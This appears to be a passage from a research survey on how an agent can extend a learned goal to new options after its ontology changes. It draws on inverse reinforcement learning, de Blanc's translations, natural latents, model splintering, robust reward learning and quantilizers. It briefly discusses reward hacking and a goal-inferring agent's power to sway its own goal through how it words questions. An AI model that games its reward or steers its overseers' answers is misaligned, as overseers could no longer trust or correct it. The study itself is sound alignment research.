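With strict maximisers, the problem arises earlier, when the observer infers the reward from behaviour. Their choices don't show how much worse the other options are than the best one, so an inferred reward can match those choices perfectly and still be wrong by any amount about the other options' values. The theorems therefore rely on the bonus for randomness. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect similar guarantees to be hard to obtain without it, unless the observer restricts the possible rewards in some other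 way.

Random choice also smooths the jump. A Boltzmann-rational collector with $\beta = 1$, choosing only between the two new options, takes the lattice 47% of the time at $w = 0.54$ and 52% at $w = 0.55$. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves more generally that with an entropy bonus there is a single best policy, which changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in reward. That multiple grows as the agent's choices become less random. With $\beta = 10$, the collector goes from taking the lattice 23% of the time to 73% for the same change in $w$.

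### Experiments on transferring rewards

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested their theory on a windy grid of 36 squares. They recorded one expert in a north wind and another in an east wind, fitted a reward to both, and used it in a south wind and on a calm grid where each move led in a different direction than before. The stronger the wind in the two recorded environments, the larger the second principal angle between them and the better the fitted reward transferred. The method needed a lot of data, as the fitted reward kept getting closer to the true one when they increased the number of recorded runs from each expert from a thousand to a million.

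Years earlier, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) had tested transfer in harder simulations in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They learned rewards from an expert in a maze, then moved a wall to block the expert's route. When the learned reward could depend only on the state, new agents consistently found their way around the wall. When it could also depend on the action, they headed down the old route. The researchers also shrank and disabled two legs of a four-legged robot. With the state-only reward, the robot learned to crawl forwards on its other two legs and scored 130, compared with 316 for training on the true reward and −59 for a policy copied from the intact robot.

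Fu and colleagues proved that such a reward transfers to any transition law if the true reward also depends only on the state and all the states are linked under the old law. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of links connects them. A state that no known action leads to has no links, so this result doesn't cover the press either.

A learned reward can fail even when the environment stays the same. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained an agent and a reward function together, using simulated judgements about which of two short stretches of behaviour was better. They then froze the reward function and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In a simulated running task, training the original agent for longer improved its performance but made the new agents perform worse. McKinney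 and colleagues suspect that the better-trained agent supplied too few examples of anything other than good running.

A simpler task with two rooms shows how this can happen. The true reward was for staying in the inner room. The original agent stayed there, so there was little data about the outer room, and the learned reward function sometimes gave high values to places in it. The original agent seldom reached those places, but some of the new agents found them and earned almost no true reward. The changed agent is more like these new agents than the original one, because it starts with a reward fitted to a narrow path through the world and searches more widely.

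*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeated the check with a method that uses feedback to correct a flawed reward function. New agents trained from scratch on the corrected rewards did almost as well as possible in simulations of traffic, blood sugar control and a pandemic. But in the blood sugar task, the new agent did worse when it trained for much longer than the agent used during the repair. The corrected reward was reliable only for agents that searched roughly as much as the one used to correct it.

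Villin and colleagues tested the theory most directly. They built sets of ten environments with chosen principal angles. Each environment had 20 states and 5 actions. The environments differed from one another by about the same amount in some sets and by uneven amounts in others. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the learner's loss in the worst of 1,000 unseen environments.

| What the learner used | Loss × 100, even differences | Loss × 100, uneven differences |
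|---|---|---|
| reward fitted to environments the learner picked | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| reward fitted to all ten in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| reward fitted to one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| policy copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

With only one environment to learn from, fitting a reward did worse than copying the policy. People usually prefer a reward because it transfers, but here it transferred only when the record covered several environments. The comparison puts the fitted reward at a disadvantage, because every pair of state and action could have its own reward and the researchers counted only the worst case. A goal with a simpler structure, such as a weighted sum of lattice and sparkle, would leave less room for error. All the environments also had the same states and actions, so the test didn't include anything as new as the press.

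Better statistical methods can remove some of the error in a fitted reward, but not the ambiguity. Hao and colleagues compared fitting the reward first and then planning in the new environment with solving both problems together. In the two-step method, any error left in the fitted reward carries directly into the plan. Solving the problems together cancels this effect except for much smaller terms, and a simulation of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory. With unlimited data, however, both methods arrive at the same reward, because both use the same convention to settle what the old behaviour doesn't determine.

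The earlier agent's failures may be a useful part of its record. In another experiment, Villin and colleagues let the learner choose among 100 random mazes, and it often chose mazes where walls cut off every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random among the squares it can reach, which shows that it values them all equally. A record of days when the collector could find no diamonds, but could pick up anything else on the hillside, could be informative in the same way.

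## Choosing among the utilities that fit

The collector's choices among natural stones don't determine its weight $w$ on lattice. The pressed lattice, D, is better than the cut glass, E, if $w$ is above $6/11$, so those choices don't determine which one it should take. Researchers have suggested several ways to extend an old goal, not all of which lead to the same choice.

### Translating the old utility

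De Blanc carries the old utility function from one ontology to the other by comparing the two ontologies, without using the record of choices. Each ontology has a finite set of states that the agent can't observe directly. At every step the agent sends a motor symbol (its action), the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor symbol. For each action $a$, a table $T^a$ gives the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. Another table, $Z$, gives the probability of each sensor symbol in each state.

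The old utility function $U$ covers only the old states. De Blanc therefore looks for a map $\varphi$ that turns each new state $s$ into a probability distribution over old states, and gives $s$ the average of their utilities:

$$U'(s) = \sum_i \varphi(i \mid s)\,U(i).$$

To find $\varphi$, he adds a second map $\psi$ from old states to new ones and asks that each ontology be able to simulate the other. One can take a new state, translate it into the old ontology, predict the result of an action there and translate the prediction back. The answer should be close to what the new ontology predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two ontologies should predict similar sensor readings. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is larger the worse one probability distribution approximates another, and chooses the maps that minimise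 the total:

$$\sum_a \mathrm{KL}(T_1^a \,\|\, \psi T_0^a \varphi) + \mathrm{KL}(Z_1 \,\|\, Z_0\varphi) + \sum_a \mathrm{KL}(T_0^a \,\|\, \varphi T_1^a \psi) + \mathrm{KL}(Z_0 \,\|\, Z_1\psi).$$

The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new ontologies.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc thought that it should still go to the right end. He allowed that, at a stretch, it might stop one square short, since the corridor is longer than it expected. In the old corridor, both readings of its goal pick out the same square, because the right end is three steps from the left end.

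De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points and kept the best map. This map sends each end of the new corridor to the matching end of the old one. It sends the second and fourth squares to the old second and third, and the middle square to each of those two with a probability of about one half. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else. If the agent had wanted the third of the four squares, the same map would have given the fourth of the five squares a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5.

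Both ontologies must share the same motor and sensor symbols. De Blanc treated these as fixed by the agent's body and left replacing motors as an open problem, so his method covers new plans made of old movements. It applies to D if the collector could always pour powder and pull levers and only learned from chemistry which sequence yields lattice, but not if the collector needs a new arm to work the press.

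De Blanc doesn't mention that the averaging also limits how much a new option can be worth, since an average of old utilities can't exceed the largest of them. If the best state in the old ontology was holding a stone like A, worth 3, then no amount of lattice or sparkle can be worth more than 3, and the collector has no reason to leave the hillside. Under the linear fits, by contrast, A always lost. A new option can win under de Blanc's translation only if the old ontology already included stones worth more than any the collector had found.

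If it did, the choice between D and E depends on how the earlier collector examined its stones. If it only looked at them, cut glass resembles a very fine stone and dull lattice resembles gravel, so the map ranks E higher. If it also scratched them, and fine stones resisted, then the lattice resembles a fine stone in that respect and the glass doesn't. The map can't fully match both the looking and the scratching. Since the formula adds up the mismatch over all actions with equal weight, a collector with five ways of scratching and one way of looking may get a different translation from one with five ways of looking and one way of scratching. I don't see why the number of ways to scratch a stone should determine what the collector wanted.

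In *Extension & Universality*, the blog author srconstantin proposed a check on such translations. If the agent uses the best map of roughly de Blanc's kind, a desirable change of ontology should leave the best decision the best. Every linear fit passes this check on A, B and C, because A stays ahead of the other two, but every linear fit fails it on all five options, including the one with the collector's true weights. The check can catch a translation that changes the old ranking, but it can't help choose among the linear fits when D and E are added.

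### Valuing options by their attributes

The formula $wx + vy$ values an option by its attributes, so it can score options the collector has never seen. Economists tested this approach on commuters in the 1970s. Before the Bay Area Rapid Transit railway (BART) opened around San Francisco, the economist Daniel McFadden set out to use commuters' existing travel choices to forecast how many people would ride it.

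His model gives the probability that a person picks option $i$ from a set $C$ as

$$P(i \mid C) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot z_i}}{\sum_{j \in C} e^{\theta \cdot z_j}},$$

where $z_i$ lists attributes such as cost, time on board and walking time, and $\theta$ lists their weights. This is Boltzmann rationality with a utility that is a weighted sum. Data on cars and buses supply the weights, and the train then enters as one more list of minutes and cents.

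According to McFadden's *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (2002), the official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of trips to work, while his team forecast 6.3%. In 1975 the team interviewed the same people again and found that the share was 6.2%.

The agreement is less impressive in Train (1977), *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models*. Train fitted such a model to 771 workers surveyed before the opening. He treated reaching BART on foot, by bus and by car as three separate options. The table groups his results as percentages of trips to work. For the last two columns, he removed the option of walking to BART and the four people in the later sample who had chosen it.

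| Way to work | Predicted | Actual | Predicted without walking to BART | Actual without walking to BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car alone | 53.2 | 59.5 | 55.8 | 59.9 |
| carpool | 21.0 | 21.6 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| bus | 13.6 | 12.1 | 14.9 | 12.2 |
| BART, on foot | 7.5 | 0.6 | – | – |
| BART, by bus or car | 4.8 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 6.2 |

With all the options included, the model predicted a share of 12.3% for BART, but the actual share was 6.8%. McFadden's published figures for car, carpool, bus and BART match the last two columns. The famous comparison therefore seems to leave out the new option that the model got most wrong, and to have done so after the outcome was known. McFadden wrote that his team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons" and had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport.

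One possible cause was a known defect of the model, which assumes that the ratio between the probabilities of any two options doesn't depend on what else is available. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time, and the bus company then paints every second bus blue. The model treats the blue bus as a new option with the same attributes as the red one, so it predicts that the commuter will choose each of the three options a third of the time. In reality the commuter would still drive half the time and split the other half between the two colours of bus.

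Train couldn't drop this property, because it allowed him to add BART to a model fitted without BART. He tried two other models in which people first choose between driving alone, a carpool and public transport, and then choose a kind of public transport. The original model overpredicted public transport use by 37%, and the other two by 35% and 22%, so the red-bus problem explained only part of the error.

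After BART opened, Train fitted the model again to the new choices and found a better explanation. Something missing from his list of attributes discouraged people from walking to BART but not to a bus. He pointed out that data on old options can't reveal the value of an important attribute that only a new option has. Faulty data also contributed, since the later figures for walking times to the bus were probably too short.

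The collector can run into both problems. If it makes Boltzmann-style mistakes and $w$ is exactly $6/11$, it takes D and E equally often. Adding a second press that makes identical lattice would raise the share of lattice to about two thirds, although the collector's goal hasn't changed. It can avoid this by grouping near-identical options before it chooses. It has no similar remedy when a new option has an attribute missing from its record. If pressed lattice smells of sulphur and no natural stone ever did, its past choices don't reveal whether it minds the smell.

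The commuters' choices showed how they traded cost, time and walking distance against one another, because these varied separately from trip to trip. The collector's record lacked this kind of variation, but even one choice that had it could be enough. Suppose the collector had once chosen between a stone like A and a piece of quartz with no diamond lattice and a sparkle of 6.6. The quartz is worth $6.6v$ and A is worth 3, so the two are equal when $v = 5/11$, which is the same as $w = 6/11$. A collector that took A should now take the lattice, and one that took the quartz should take the glass. This inference still depends on the behaviour model, because it fails if the collector mistook the quartz for diamond.

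### Preferring concepts that survive a change of ontology

An agent with no such lucky choice on record might prefer the fit that uses the more natural concept. It would then need a definition of "natural" that isn't just its own taste. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) offers one based on which concepts translate between ontologies.

They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains the observations with latents, variables that the agent doesn't observe but uses in its model. Alice wants to know when her latent $\Lambda$ is sure to be a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's turns out to be. The setting assumes that the two agree on the probabilities of all observations and that each agent's latent accounts for the whole connection between $X_1$ and $X_2$. For Alice, this second assumption, called mediation, is

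$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent also satisfies a condition called redundancy, which requires that either part of the world be enough to work it out:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in a closed container is approximately a natural latent. We can determine it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about one chunk from the details of a distant one.

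Bob's latent accounts for the whole connection between $X_1$ and $X_2$, so whatever they have in common must pass through it. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine Alice's latent $\Lambda$, then Bob's latent must determine $\Lambda$ too. For the converse, Bob can use $X_1$ itself as his latent, since no connection remains to be explained once he knows $X_1$. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if $X_1$ determines it. Bob could equally use $X_2$, so $X_2$ must determine it as well.

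The result still holds approximately when there are small errors. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair flip. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

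Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use such latents to make their concepts compatible with theories nobody has invented yet. The earlier collector's concept would have qualified. Let $X_1$ be how a stone looks and $X_2$ how well it resists scratching. In natural stones, either one is enough to determine the grade, and suppose the grade explains all the connection between them. Any later chemistry that makes the same predictions about natural stones, and explains why fine looks go with hardness, must then contain enough information to recover the grade.

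The concept translates perfectly in the cases where the collector didn't need help, but that guarantee doesn't cover D and E. Under the old ontology, looks and hardness agreed with probability 1. Under the new one they can disagree, so the two ontologies no longer assign the same probabilities to the observations. Cut glass would get one grade from its looks and a different one from a scratch test.

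The collector could instead ask which of its two new concepts is natural in the new world. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ now be two chips from the same lump. Each chip reveals whether the lump is diamond or glass, but little about its sparkle, which depends largely on the cut and polish of the surface. By this test the material is closer to a natural latent than sparkle is, which favours D. But if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are views of the lump from two sides, both reveal the sparkle about equally well. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can agree on how to divide up the world, and they note that some pairs of observations have no natural latent.

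When nothing else separates the fitted utilities, I would lean towards the one that uses more natural concepts. Other minds are likely to share such concepts, and an earlier agent with limited powers of thought probably built its goal from them. But some goals rest on less natural concepts, such as sparkle, which people pay a lot for. Preferring the shortest program instead is worse, since Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the simplest explanations of behaviour include degenerate ones.

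### Armstrong's account of model splintering

Armstrong himself came to treat the change from Greek to quantum physics as an extreme case of something more common, which he called model splintering. He describes a model of the world by the features it mentions, the situations it covers and the probabilities it assigns. A refined model covers the same situations with at least as good predictions, and may have more features. Let $q$ be the map that takes a situation in the refined model and forgets the new features. A reward function $R^*$ on the refined model extends the old $R$ if

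$$R^*(e) = R(q(e))$$

for every refined situation $e$ that corresponds to an old one.

He illustrates this with a factory that sorts red cubes from blue eggs. The red cubes are also smooth and don't glow in the dark, while the blue eggs are furry and glow. If the old reward counted red objects, a reward that counts smooth objects, cubes, or objects that don't glow extends it equally well. Any weighted sum of the four counts does too, if the weights add to 1. The collector's condition $w + v = 1$ comes from the same requirement.

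Having many extensions does no harm as long as the features occur together everywhere the agent will operate. Armstrong says that the reward splinters when its simple, natural extensions disagree about situations the agent may face. He admitted that this definition depends heavily on "simple" and "natural", which he hadn't made precise. He and Rebecca Gorman later distinguished value splintering, which happens to a goal when the concepts behind it break down, from value extrapolation, which extends the goal to the new model. They use "concept extrapolation" for extending any concept in this way, whether or not a goal depends on it.

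The order of discoveries can also matter. Suppose the collector learns optics first. It has a feature for sparkle but none for lattice, so it adopts "collect sparkle", which looks like the only natural extension. When it learns chemistry a year later, its goal is already defined in terms of sparkle, so nothing seems ambiguous and it takes the glass without hesitation. If it had learned chemistry first, it would have settled on lattice just as readily. Armstrong advises checking each new model against the original situations and the original reward, not only against the latest extension. A collector that does so will notice the ambiguity whichever science it learns first.

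The ambiguities an agent notices also depend on what it has seen. In his AXRP interview, Armstrong described a program that learns to classify pictures with one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. The program could use hundreds, because every curve of every digit is enough to tell the pictures apart. If it then sees unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one, it learns that the top and bottom digits are the features that can vary separately. Pictures that mix the left half of one digit with the right half of another would lead it to different features. For the collector, D and E are like the unlabelled pictures. They show that lattice and sparkle can vary separately, but they don't label either one as the goal.

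### Carbon-13 and the need for wider goals

Armstrong had hoped to extend an old goal by fitting past decisions, but he later gave an argument that undermines this hope even for the smallest change he could think of. An agent has learned to make diamonds from carbon-12, the common form of carbon. In its training data, carbon-12 in a diamond arrangement counts as good, and other arrangements and other elements count as bad. Then the agent gains access to carbon-13, which has one more neutron. It could treat carbon-13 like carbon-12, so that a diamond made of it is good, or like a different element, so that it is always bad. Both rules fit all the training data.

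Armstrong concluded that the question of what such an agent should do has no answer. Any method that produces one adds an assumption, and so does any definition. For example, counting carbon atoms bound to four others, as Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* does, assumes that neutrons don't matter.

In the real world, about one carbon atom in a hundred is carbon-13, so a collector of natural diamonds would already have been collecting it. The method still fails, because a utility function that gives those atoms no value would lower the value of every natural diamond by about 1% and leave their ranking nearly unchanged.

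Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised an extreme version of the worry. A person who has always wanted a high bank balance might, consistently with all the data, want a low one as soon as the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. Armstrong answered that an agent should ignore such reversals unless the person's behaviour gives some evidence of them. It is sensible for the agent to keep valuing what it valued before, but this rule doesn't decide the carbon-13 case. All the old diamonds were made of carbon with six neutrons, so the agent would be following the rule whether it went on valuing the carbon or the six neutrons.

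In 2015 Armstrong treated new options as an ordinary difficulty of inferring goals. He later thought that no amount of clean data would help, because the old goal never covered the new case. He thought the toy example was misleading for the same reason, since an agent that wants only diamonds has nothing else to consult, while more realistic agents do.

An agent that wants diamonds for a larger purpose, such as a wedding ring or a company's profits, can ask whether carbon-13 serves that purpose. If diamonds are one of several things it values for their own sake, it can look for an extension that suits the others. An agent that also loves beauty might accept carbon-13, while one obsessed with purity might refuse it. Armstrong regarded this as guidance rather than a strong reason. Finally, the agent or its designer may have meta-preferences, preferences about how the agent's preferences should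 develop.

Each of these could settle the choice between D and E. A collector that sold its stones to toolmakers for drill tips should take the lattice, and one that used them to decorate a chapel should take the glass. If a collector had no further use for its stones but also hoarded mirrors and polished brass, that is some evidence that it valued sparkle. A meta-preference against being fooled by appearances favours D, while a preference for whatever the collector would have admired on sight favours E.

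Wider goals help because one discovery rarely disturbs all of an agent's concepts. Learning about neutrons, for example, doesn't change the concept of profit. But other discoveries can still break a wider goal into parts. Armstrong's example is honour, which people in many societies treated as a single thing but which includes reputation, chastity, vengeance and personal integrity. An ancient Greek machine with the wider goal of increasing honour would have had little to guide it once those parts separated. Meta-preferences have the same weakness, because they also use concepts from the old ontology. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong considered extending the ordinary preferences first and then fitting them to the meta-preferences, or doing the reverse, and said he didn't know which would work better.

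People have nevertheless carried values through large changes. Armstrong cites the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The result goes against what the writers intended, but he thinks the path through history was fairly straight. Nobody could have derived the later view from a record of how eighteenth-century legislators voted, because it took further argument about what the principle was for.

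### Asking the people concerned

If the old goal came from someone else, the agent can ask them, and it only has to ask whether to bring lattice or glass. A question about natural stones would be wasted because the fits don't differ on those, and a question about the exact value of $w$ would be hard to answer.

Armstrong described a benchmark that tests this step. An AI learns from pictures of smiling people, each picture with the word "happy" written on it, and pictures of unsmiling people, each with the word "sad". It then sees pictures in which the faces and words don't match, and has to produce several candidates for what its reward might mean, here a reward for smiles and a reward for the written word. A person can then pick one. Armstrong noted that seeing exactly two candidates in these data takes human judgement, and that a program could find many more. If the right candidate isn't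 on the list, the person can't find it by picking the best of those that are.

McFadden reports that since the 1970s economists have become much better at forecasting demand for new products by asking people what they would choose in carefully constructed hypothetical cases. These cases can combine attributes in ways that no existing product does. For example, the collector's owner could compare a bright stone without lattice to a dull one full of it before either exists. This separates the two attributes, which a record from several different environments couldn't do.

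An owner who answers like a Boltzmann-rational chooser will seldom make a serious mistake, so systematic errors are a greater concern. McFadden warns that people's perceptions are sensitive to context, particularly when they choose among unfamiliar alternatives, as they do in every question about a new option. The owner may prefer "real diamond" to "glass" and also prefer "a brilliant jewel" to "a dull grey lump", even if the jewel is the glass and the lump is the diamond. Armstrong distinguishes between preferences that people already have but never expressed in enough detail, which more questions will bring out, and preferences that people form only when asked. The two look alike from outside. In the second case the wording may decide the answer, so an agent that chooses the wording has a good deal of influence over its own goal.

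The changed agent in Armstrong's original proposal may have nobody to ask except a copy of its earlier self, which has no concept of lattice. The changed agent may also have to act before it has chosen one of the utilities that fit.

Even a sincere and well-informed answer settles only the choice it was about. If the owner prefers D to E, the collector learns that $w$ is above $6/11$, or about 0.55. Suppose the collector later discovers how to grow a stone with 6 units each of lattice and sparkle. That stone is worth 6 under every linear fit, and D is worth $10w$, so the new stone is better only if $w$ is below 0.6. The owner's earlier answer is consistent with values of $w$ on either side of 0.6, so the collector has to ask again.

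## Acting while the fitted utilities still disagree

A collector with nobody to ask still has to take something home, even though any weight $w$ on lattice between 0 and 1 remains possible. It can look for a choice that is acceptable under every fitted utility, or it can stay close to what the earlier agent did.

### The best guarantee

A cautious agent might rate each option by its lowest value under any remaining fit and take the highest-rated one. A is always worth 3, but D (worth $10w$) and E (worth $12(1-w)$) could each be worth nothing. The cautious collector therefore keeps taking A, although every linear fit ranks at least one of D and E above it.

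The answer changes if the collector can draw lots. If it takes D with probability $p$ and E otherwise, the expected value is

$$10wp + 12(1-w)(1-p).$$

The lottery's value doesn't depend on $w$ if $10p = 12(1-p)$, which gives $p = 6/11$. The lottery is then worth $60/11$, or about 5.45, under every linear fit. No other choice among the five options guarantees more, because none of them is worth more than that at $w = 6/11$.

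The collector benefits from the lottery only if it commits to the outcome in advance. Suppose the lottery picks D. The lattice in front of the collector is still worth nothing if $w = 0$, and A is still worth 3, so a collector that applies the cautious rule again will go back to A.

### Unknown attitudes to risk

The calculation also assumes that a 50% chance of 10 is as good as a certain 5. Suppose the collector's utility is really $\sqrt{wx + vy}$, which ranks the natural stones in the same order but makes the collector averse to risk. A is now worth $\sqrt 3 \approx 1.732$. If $w = 1$, the lottery is worth

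$$\tfrac{6}{11}\sqrt{10} \approx 1.725,$$

and if $w = 0$, it is worth only 1.575. Changing the odds doesn't help, since no lottery between D and E guarantees more than about 1.65. The cautious collector goes back to A.

The agent can't work out from its past choices which utility is right, because those choices involved no risk. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, study agents that maximise the expected value of $U(G)$, where $G$ is the total reward and $U$ is an increasing function that expresses the agent's attitude to risk. They prove that if every action has only one possible result, all such functions lead to the same best plans. They also prove that a $U$ matching an agent's behaviour in one environment can predict the wrong behaviour in another with a different transition law.

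Past choices between gambles would help tell the fitted utilities apart. A collector with a linear utility prefers a 55% chance of A and a 45% chance of C to a guaranteed B, with expected utilities of 2.1 and 2. A collector with a square-root utility prefers B, by 1.414 to 1.403. But gambles among natural stones only test utilities between 1 and 3, while D and E can be worth up to 10 and 12, and attitudes to risk may change with the amounts at stake. Lazzati and Metelli expect most people to prefer a guaranteed €50 to a chance of €150 if they have earned nothing so far, but to take the chance if they already have €1,000.

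The collector may be able to hedge without gambling. If it chooses every day for 11 days, it can take D on six days and E on five, which yields 60 units each of lattice and sparkle. That total is worth 60 under every linear fit, compared with 33 for taking A every day, and any increasing function of the total preserves that ranking. If the collector instead adds up the square roots of each day's value, taking A every day scores slightly higher when $w = 1$, at 19.05 compared with 18.97.

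A single stone that combines both properties would be better still. With the mixtures described earlier, which satisfy $x/10 + y/12 \le 1$, the collector could make a stone with 5.45 units each of lattice and sparkle. Like a natural stone, it has the same value under every linear fit (5.45) and involves no risk. It also beats A under the square root and under the utilities equal to the smaller or the larger of $x$ and $y$.

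### Measuring the worst loss

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extend the worst-case approach to many kinds of data and many uses. The data leave a set $\mathcal{R}$ of possible reward functions, called the feasible set. For each intended use, a loss $L(r, x)$ measures how bad a choice $x$ would be if $r$ were the true reward. They recommend the choice with the smallest worst-case loss, and call that loss the uninformativeness of the data for the use:

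$$\mathcal{I} = \min_x \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} L(r, x).$$

The earlier test by Skalse and colleagues shows only whether the data are enough, while Lazzati and Metelli's number also shows how much an agent could lose if they aren't.

For planning in a new environment, $L$ is regret, the amount by which a plan falls short of the best plan under the same reward function. This changes the collector's odds.

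| Choice | Value if $w = 0$ | Value if $w = 1$ | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| D | 0 | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| E | 12 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| D with probability 6/11, otherwise E | 5.45 | 5.45 | 5.45 | 6.55 |
| D with probability 5/11, otherwise E | 6.55 | 4.55 | 4.55 | 5.45 |

The last lottery has the smallest possible regret, so the uninformativeness of the collector's record is 5.45 for a choice from all five options. It is zero for a choice from A, B and C.

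Lazzati and Metelli give an algorithm, Rob-ReL, for the simpler task of estimating how much someone prefers one policy to another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in value that the feasible set allows and returns the midpoint, so the error can't exceed half the range, $\mathcal{I}$. Their main theorem shows that when the policies and transition laws are estimated from samples, with high probability the error is at most $\mathcal{I} + \epsilon$ and the algorithm's estimate of $\mathcal{I}$ is within $\epsilon$ of the true value. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to $1/\epsilon^2$, so making $\epsilon$ ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many.

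In the paper's example, Alice likes balls, squares and triangles to different degrees. Given six facts about her tastes, Rob-ReL estimates how much she prefers always steering right on a certain road to always steering left. The feasible set allows any value from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm returns the midpoint, 0.2, with a possible error of up to 0.82. The true value is 0.39. An observer who picked an arbitrary reward function from the set could have been wrong by up to 1.64. Even the best estimate does not show which policy Alice prefers, because the range includes both positive and negative values.

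Both ways of measuring the worst case depend on which fitted utilities the agent considers. Suppose the collector adds the habit-keeping utility, which gives natural stones their old values and everything else 0. Any lottery between D and E might then be worth nothing, so A again has the highest guaranteed value. The regret rule still selects the last lottery in the table, because its regret under the habit-keeping utility is only 3. But a bonus of up to 20 for stones that formed underground would raise that lottery's largest regret to about 18.5, while A's would stay at 9.

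An agent can average over the fitted utilities instead of planning for the worst case. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, prefer averaging when no further information is available. They object that worst-case planning can be too cautious and hard to compute, and that it requires an arbitrary limit on the size of the rewards. A plan's expected value is linear in the reward, so the plan with the best average value is the best plan under the average reward.

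If the collector considers all values of $w$ equally likely, the average is 0.5 and it takes the glass. If it considers high values somewhat more likely, so that the average passes $6/11$, it takes the lattice. Lazzati and Metelli show that even a uniform distribution over rewards can favour some policies before the observer has seen any behaviour, and they construct distributions that treat the possible expert policies equally. Treating policies equally doesn't by itself help the collector choose, because every $w$ leads to the same past policy.

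### Sampling from past behaviour

In the month she objected to Armstrong's proposal, Jessica Taylor published a different way to act on a utility function that may be wrong. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the research institute where she worked, describes an agent she called a quantilizer. The agent starts with a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of the distribution. With $q = 1$ it imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches zero it tends toward picking the best action in that distribution.

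Let $b(a)$ be the base probability of action $a$, and $P(a)$ the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Keeping only a fraction $q$ of the distribution and scaling it back up to 1 multiplies each probability by at most $1/q$. If $c(a) \ge 0$ is a cost that the utility function leaves out, then

$$P(a) \le \frac{b(a)}{q} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sum_a P(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a b(a)\,c(a).$$

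An agent that samples from the top 10% therefore causes at most 10 times the expected damage of the base distribution, and one that samples from the top 1% causes at most 100 times. These limits hold even if nobody knows how much damage each action would cause. If one action in a thousand would cause damage of 5,000 and the rest are harmless, the expected damage of the base distribution is 5. The first agent's expected damage is then at most 50, while a maximiser that ranks the harmful action highest causes damage of 5,000 every time.

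Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves higher expected utility. An agent that gave any action a probability above $b(a)/q$ would break the bound if that action were the only harmful one. The agent therefore does best by giving the highest-utility actions exactly $b(a)/q$ each until the probabilities add up to 1, as a quantilizer does.

For the collector, the natural base distribution is its own past behaviour. If it made Boltzmann-style mistakes with $\beta = 1$, it took A about 67% of the time, so a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ always takes A. D and E have a base probability of zero, so no value of $q$ will select them. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates a theorem of Taylor's about actions the base distribution never takes. If an agent gives any probability to such an action, some hidden cost consistent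 with the demonstrations makes its expected performance arbitrarily bad. The quantilizer's guarantee therefore holds only because it doesn't use the new options.

The collector could add the new options to the base distribution by hand. Suppose it assigns 98% to A and 1% each to D and E. Suppose the true weight on lattice is 1, but the collector ranks its options with $w = 0.5$, so it wrongly puts E first, then D, then A. The table shows any shortfall in true value compared with A.

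| $q$ | Takes A | Takes D | Takes E | Expected cost | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.03 | 3.04 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| 0.02 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 1.5 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3 | 0 |

The cost reaches Taylor's limit in every row. The true value rises as $q$ falls to 0.02, then drops to zero when the collector takes only glass. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns about this pattern, in which lowering $q$ seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly suddenly. It also asks where a trusted base distribution would come from. The collector's record can't justify the 1% for cut glass, so whoever adds that figure is judging how safe the glass is.

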